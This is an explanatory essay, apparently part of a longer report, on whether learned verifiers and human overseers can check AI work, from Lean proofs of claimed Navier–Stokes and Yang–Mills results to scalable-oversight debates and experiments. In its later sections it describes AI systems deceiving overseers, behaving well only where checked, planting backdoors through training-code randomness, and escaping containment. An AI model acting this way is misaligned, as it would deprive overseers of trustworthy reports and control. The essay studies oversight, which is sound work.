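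This makes sense for accidental errors. If someone defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivially true.

A person has to judge whether a formal statement means what its author intended. With hundreds of new theorems at once, people may hand this job to a learned verifier. The final verdict will then be only as reliable as that verifier, even if the kernel is sound.

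### Navier–Stokes: a Lean proof that does not match the paper

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its AI had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. It claims that a solution can break down even if the force is smooth. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said that its model took about 88 hours to solve the problem and that formalisation and verification took another 17. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof.

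A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the paper's proof with the Lean code and reported on October 6 that they do not match. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, but a different one. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

If Hansen is right, the theorem is true, but the Lean proof gives no assurance about the paper's argument. That argument may be valid, or it may reach a true conclusion through a mistake, just as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. This would matter to anyone who used such papers to train a verifier. As with final-answer labels, marking the paper "correct" because a Lean proof exists would show that its conclusion is true but not that its reasoning is sound.

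One of the October manuscripts is now in a similar position. In it, OpenAI claims that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This follows if every zero either has a real part of 1/2 or is a negative even number, so the claim is true whether or not the manuscript's proof works.

### Yang–Mills: a dispute about what was proved

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Clay Institute's problem requires a proof that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense and that it has a mass gap, which rules out massless particles. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. It did not publish the 1,147-page manuscript or the Lean code, but gave a committee of five physicists access to both. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, names them in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) as Jaffe, Douglas,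 Klebanov, Nekrasov and David Gross, who leads the group.

For two weeks, outsiders could not check the claim. On November 10, the committee said it was satisfied and published around a million lines of Lean. Its members had checked that the formalisation corresponds to the problem. They still withheld the manuscript, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They released it later in November, after criticism of the secrecy.

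The main dispute is whether the formal theorem is the one the Clay Institute asked for. Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official problem description does not accept unless the proof also establishes properties of the theory, such as the mass gap.

A proof of weak existence constructs a sequence of approximations and shows that they stay within bounds, so some of them must converge to a limit. For example, the terms of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stay between 0 and 1, so part of it must converge, but the bounds alone don't determine the limit. Similarly, the proof can show that a limit exists without showing that it behaves as a physical theory should.

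The kernel can't resolve this, because it checks whether the proof establishes the formal theorem, not whether that theorem answers the Clay Institute's question. Jaffe, who wrote the official problem description with Edward Witten, is on the committee, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". Their views carry weight, but OpenAI chose the committee, and Witten's praise doesn't address the objection. Woit doesn't work through the code in his post. The code is public, so specialists can examine which properties of the limit the theorem guarantees.

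OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and of "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". Outside checks of these claims have made less progress. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the committee's assessments highly incomplete. He also objects that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, which is an essential part of the Standard Model. A valid formal proof would not answer that objection, because a kernel can't check whether a mathematical model describes the physical world.

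## Whether learned verifiers can serve as oversight

In most of the experiments so far, somebody knew the right answer and could mark the verifier's work. AI developers also hope to use verifiers to supervise systems that are more capable than the people responsible for them. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.
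2. An overseer can therefore judge the work of a more capable generator.
3. Developers can train the generator on those judgments, then use it to help judge an even more capable one.
4. So oversight can keep up with capability.

The second step doesn't follow from the first without a further assumption. "Easier" means less effort, but oversight requires few mistakes, and a judgment that takes a hundredth of the effort can still be wrong too often. The third step also assumes that the helper is trustworthy.

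### Leike's version

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and Leike wants AI to do much of it while people check the results.

His claim is narrower than the four steps suggest. He expects the method to work long enough to produce a useful automated researcher, but not indefinitely, and he would discard any of the researcher's work that people can't rigorously evaluate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he limited the first premise to "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research.

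His evidence is mostly from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. His research example is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where he estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Separate committees still agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

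That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the committees would still agree on 62.5% of the papers if each accepted a random quarter of them. The reviewers evidently detect something, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right, since they could be making the same mistakes.

Leike also gives counterexamples. For instance, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is yours. He warns that work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge than ordinary work, and that reviewing code without running it could be harder than rewriting it.

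The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes how oversight might build on itself. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, and level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. For example, they may be unable to find every bug in a large program but able to confirm one that the assistant points out. Assistants trained on level-two tasks then help people judge level-three tasks, and so on.

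The difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant. Leike worries that it may understand better than its overseers which level a task is on. It could then behave well only on the tasks they can check. He says he doesn't know how to solve this.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the first premise in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He thinks people get the idea that checking is easier than solving from the P versus NP question. But NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the question gives no evidence about problems whose solutions are hard to check.

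His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write in a single line, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

One commenter replied that an overseer can ask for a program that obviously halts and send back anything unclear, so it doesn't have to judge every possible program. Another commenter's example also shows why this helps. It is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to confirm that a large number is the product of two primes. To confirm this for 8,633, a checker who has only the number must factor it, but one who also receives 89 and 97 can multiply them and check that both are prime.

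An overseer who sends back everything unclear will send back some good work to avoid accepting bad work. In the discussion of his earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike similarly argues that precision matters much more than the true positive rate, because a developer can use more computing power to make up for rejected good proposals. But this works only if the generator sometimes produces good work that the overseer can follow.

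Wentworth's concern is mainly about adversaries. Someone who wants to hide a flaw in a program needs only one good place to hide it, but a checker has to examine the whole program. Writing secure software can therefore be easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure.

The commenter answered that a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm, so AI critics can search for flaws. The commenter cited the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The entries the commenter had looked at were fairly easy to understand once somebody explained the trick.

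This is a good argument for using critics to reject bad work, but a weaker one for relying on them to approve good work. As another participant objected, confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain. When a critic reports no flaws, the result is reassuring only if the critic would have found and reported nearly every serious flaw. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has the same limitation.

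### Where the dispute turns on the task

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024), which compares his views with those of fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that most household goods have flaws that buyers don't notice. A chair may feel comfortable in the shop but hold the sitter's neck at a bad angle, and the buyer may never connect the resulting soreness with the chair. Similarly, he argues that if an AI system needs even one property that is both essential to human survival and hard to verify, people can't safely delegate the work of aligning it.

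A commenter objected that noticing a flaw in a chair is still easier than building a better one. That may be true, but the buyer still has a chair that hurts their neck. Oversight depends on judging well enough, and judging can be easier than producing without meeting that standard.

Some participants in the discussion of Leike's proposal tried to quantify the danger. If 2^200 possible alignment proposals look promising to a reviewer and 2^100 of them are correct, a random promising proposal has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct, or about 1 in 10^30. But generators don't choose proposals at random. A commenter pointed out that, by the same calculation, nearly all human proposals would be wrong too, and that judging how likely people are to write persuasive nonsense takes more than counting the possibilities.

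How the generator finds its proposals makes a large difference. A generator that imitates careful researchers will tend to make the sort of mistakes they make, while one trained to get high scores from a reviewer will tend to find whatever persuades the reviewer, as the experiments on overoptimisation showed. Review time also matters. One participant thought that deceiving people is clearly easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that this changes quickly when reviewers have more time and help from critics of similar ability.

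Both sides agree that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising good work is often far easier than producing it. Wentworth thinks this is because these fields define precisely what researchers are looking for, which he thinks alignment does not. His opponent puts alignment "somewhere in the middle" and says some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also emphasises this variation.

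Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people couldn't recognise a good proposal from a human researcher either, so the field would be in trouble with or without AI. Another participant feared that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography.

### People working with model critics

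In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People found more flaws when they could read the critiques, whether the summary was written by a model, by a person, or by a person who had deliberately included a subtle flaw.

With the model's help, people found about 50% more flaws, according to Leike, who worked on the study. He was surprised that a model that wasn't superhuman could help so much on a task that isn't hard for people, and suggested that the labelers may not have been very careful. The percentage also doesn't show how many flaws people still missed. If there were 100 flaws, people could have found 30 instead of 20, or 90 instead of 60.

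The researchers also asked whether a model notices flaws it doesn't mention. They compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well its critiques explained what was wrong. The difference is called the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap would be a problem for oversight, because people relying on a critic would not hear about flaws it could detect.

Leike describes the gap as surprisingly small and says the team later struggled to produce a clear example of it, even with simple tasks designed for the purpose. But the gap didn't shrink as models grew larger. Measuring it also requires knowing which answers are bad, so the result doesn't show what a model might leave out when nobody knows which ones are.

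For tasks without an answer key, Leike recommends a randomised trial with planted flaws:

1. Take a real response from an AI system.
2. Make a second version with a subtle flaw.
3. Show each evaluator one version at random, with or without an AI assistant.
4. Count how often evaluators find the planted flaw.

The researchers know where the planted flaw is even if they can't judge the rest of the response. However, an assistant might learn to recognise altered text instead of learning to find mistakes. Planted flaws can also be too easy to find. Leike acknowledges that this affected the comparison in the summary experiment, since the people who added flaws didn't always choose hard ones.

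McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into model-written code and described them, and the researchers used these examples to train a critic based on GPT-4. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

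But the critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. An overseer who believes such a report will reject correct code, and one who has seen too many false reports may start to ignore accurate ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent ones. So the human reviewers helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, which fits the view that people can confirm a specific claim more easily than they can search for problems.

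### Finding a flaw and naming it

An overseer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. To measure this, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had either confirmed that each solution was correct or identified its flaws.

The researchers asked eight language models to judge whether a solution was flawed and to identify the flaw. On several datasets, human experts did the same. The first two columns of numbers in this table are F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate. The other two give the share of flaws identified correctly.

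| Material | Detection, experts | Detection, best model | Flaw identified, experts | Flaw identified, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.55 | 0.94 | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 0.89 | 0.97 | 60% | 77% |
| Law | 0.91 | 0.90 | 59% | 82% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 85% | 82% |
| Lojban | 0.92 | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

The single clinician who judged the medical questions scored 0.55, which is poor, since a verifier that accepted every solution would score about 0.44. A group might have done better. On surgery, where three clinicians decided by majority vote, the experts and the models did about equally well. The experts judged only a sample of the surgery and Lojban material, so small differences there mean little.

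Detecting that a solution is flawed and identifying the flaw turned out to be partly separate skills. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones but worse at identifying the flaws. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed science solutions. OpenAI's o3 identified it in 79% when it could also see a correct solution, though the margins of error overlap and no such solution is available for an unsolved problem.

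The models and the experts both did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these and the experts in 26%. A correct conclusion gives the reader no reason to look for a mistake. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some of the apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

Another language model judged whether each explanation matched the experts' description, which may have favoured certain styles of explanation. Recchia and colleagues also caution that the flaws they tested may differ from those a deceptive model would produce. The results are good evidence that models can already outperform individual experts at some kinds of checking, but weaker evidence about whether the same models could catch a system that was trying to evade detection.

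### When verifiers share blind spots

A second verifier helps only if it catches flaws that the first one misses. Suppose each of two verifiers misses 20% of flaws, and the developer accepts a solution only if both pass it. Together they will miss 4% of flaws (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same ones.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. If m is the share of flaws that each verifier misses and ρ the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

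m² + ρm(1 − m).

| Correlation | Missed by both | Share of the first verifier's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The second verifier catches 80% of all flaws in every row, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the difference. A developer has to test the verifiers on the same flawed solutions and count how often they miss the same ones.

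Correlated errors are likely because language models learn from much of the same text and often from one another's output. If a misconception is common in that text, the generator may repeat it and the verifiers may all accept it. This would help explain why some wrong answers to mathematics problems fooled most judges on a panel, and why models tended to accept mistakes by models similar to themselves.

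Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers needed a measure that allows for accuracy. Theirs has the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. In the example with two verifiers, independent errors would lead to the same verdict on 68% of flaws, because both would catch 64% and both would miss 4%. If they actually agreed on 84%, the formula would give 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. The researchers' version also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each answer, so two models that make the same mistake count as more similar than two that make different ones.

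"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" reports that language-model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. It also reports that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This weakens the case that oversight will keep up with capability. Better verifiers may each miss fewer flaws, but the flaws one verifier misses may be more likely to escape the others too.

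The trend comes from models available by early 2025, and it doesn't have to continue. Developers could choose verifiers trained on different data or with different methods. They could also use checks that don't depend on a language model, such as a formal proof checker, which is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a language model.

### Oversight across a capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asks how the chance of successful oversight changes as the system under supervision becomes stronger than its overseer. The researchers treated oversight as a game between the two and rated the players with Elo scores, which are best known from chess. If the stronger player's rating is higher by D points, the weaker one wins with probability

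1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player a 9% chance of winning. But a model's skill at overseeing or deceiving can differ from its general ability, so the researchers gave each model a separate rating for each role in each game. They modelled this rating as a line that is flat for models too weak to play, rises with general ability, and flattens again once a model has mastered the game.

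They measured language models in four games: Mafia, in which some players hide their role from the others; Debate; Backdoor Code, which is about planted vulnerabilities in programs; and Wargames. They then used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This is close to Leike's series of levels.

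More levels make each gap smaller but add another chance to fail. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer in general ability, and the game favours the overseer by 600 points. (Both the advantage and the simple one-to-one relation between ability and skill are invented for this example.)

| Levels | Chance of success at each level | Chance that every level succeeds |
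|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 91% | 83% |
| 3 | 94% | 82% |
| 4 | 95% | 80% |

Two levels are best in this case. If neither side had an advantage, a single level would succeed 9% of the time and two levels only about 6%, so dividing the gap into smaller steps would lower the success rate. Nested oversight requires a game in which overseeing is easier than deceiving, much as Leike's argument requires evaluation to be easier than generation.

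With the lines they fitted to the four games, Engels and colleagues calculated these success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. None is close to what a developer would want before trusting a dangerous system. The large difference between Debate and the rest suggests the form of oversight matters a lot.

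The exact percentages deserve less weight because the researchers measured how existing models played individual games, then calculated how a chain of overseers would perform. For systems stronger than any they tested, the result depends on whether the fitted lines keep rising or flatten out, and a better method of oversight could shift those lines. In the games, one side tries to win by deception, so the results show how oversight might perform against a deceptive system but not how likely a real system is to behave that way.

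### Judging safety and honesty

A proof is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it. Safety is harder to judge because it concerns what a system would do in situations that nobody has observed. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* uses Instagram as an example of easy verification, since the site took a team of engineers years to build but takes little time to check. A visitor can quickly see that photos load and comments appear, but not whether the site would leak private messages to an attacker who sent an unusual request.

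Honesty depends on what a model believes, so checking its statements against the facts isn't enough. A model may honestly repeat an error from its training data, or dishonestly give a true but carefully selected account. Training a verifier for honesty the way developers train one for mathematics would require many examples of models known to be honest or dishonest.

The system under review may also have a reason to mislead. *Can we safely automate alignment research* therefore discusses evaluation problems separately for AIs that are working against people and AIs that aren't. In an example from Leike, a malicious system writes training code for another model and plants a backdoor by controlling only the random numbers the code uses. A reviewer who doesn't know this attack is possible will see nothing wrong. A verifier trained on ordinary programming mistakes might miss the backdoor too,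 even if its error rate on those mistakes is very low.

Trials with planted flaws can help, but only with kinds of deception that the researchers, or the models they use to plant flaws, can produce. If a generator learns which tasks people can check, good results on those tasks may be weak evidence of good results on the others.

The two kinds of error also have very different costs. Rejecting a safe system wastes money and delays its benefits. Accepting an unsafe one could cause harm that nobody can undo. If b is the benefit of using a safe system and h the harm from using an unsafe one, a developer who weighs the two equally should use the system only if the probability that it is safe is greater than

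h / (h + b).

If accepting an unsafe system does 1,000 times as much harm as accepting a safe one does good, the probability that an accepted system is safe has to exceed about 99.9% for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm. If half of all candidate systems are safe and the verifier accepts 90% of those, it can accept at most 0.09% of the unsafe ones.

Even confirming such a low rate would be difficult. A verifier that accepted none of 100 unsafe systems might still have a false positive rate of 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.09%, researchers would need to test about 3,300 unsafe cases with no false acceptances. The test cases would also have to resemble the systems the verifier will face, including any more capable than the researchers could build for the test.

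A developer can lower the required standard by limiting the harm a mistake could do. For an automated alignment researcher, Leike suggests keeping the system off the internet and not letting it run arbitrary code. He doesn't expect such limits to hold a much smarter system that tries to escape, and even a contained system's research could influence how people build the next generation of AI. But if the harm were only ten times the benefit, the same verifier could accept up to 9% of unsafe systems, and researchers could check that rate with a few dozen test cases.
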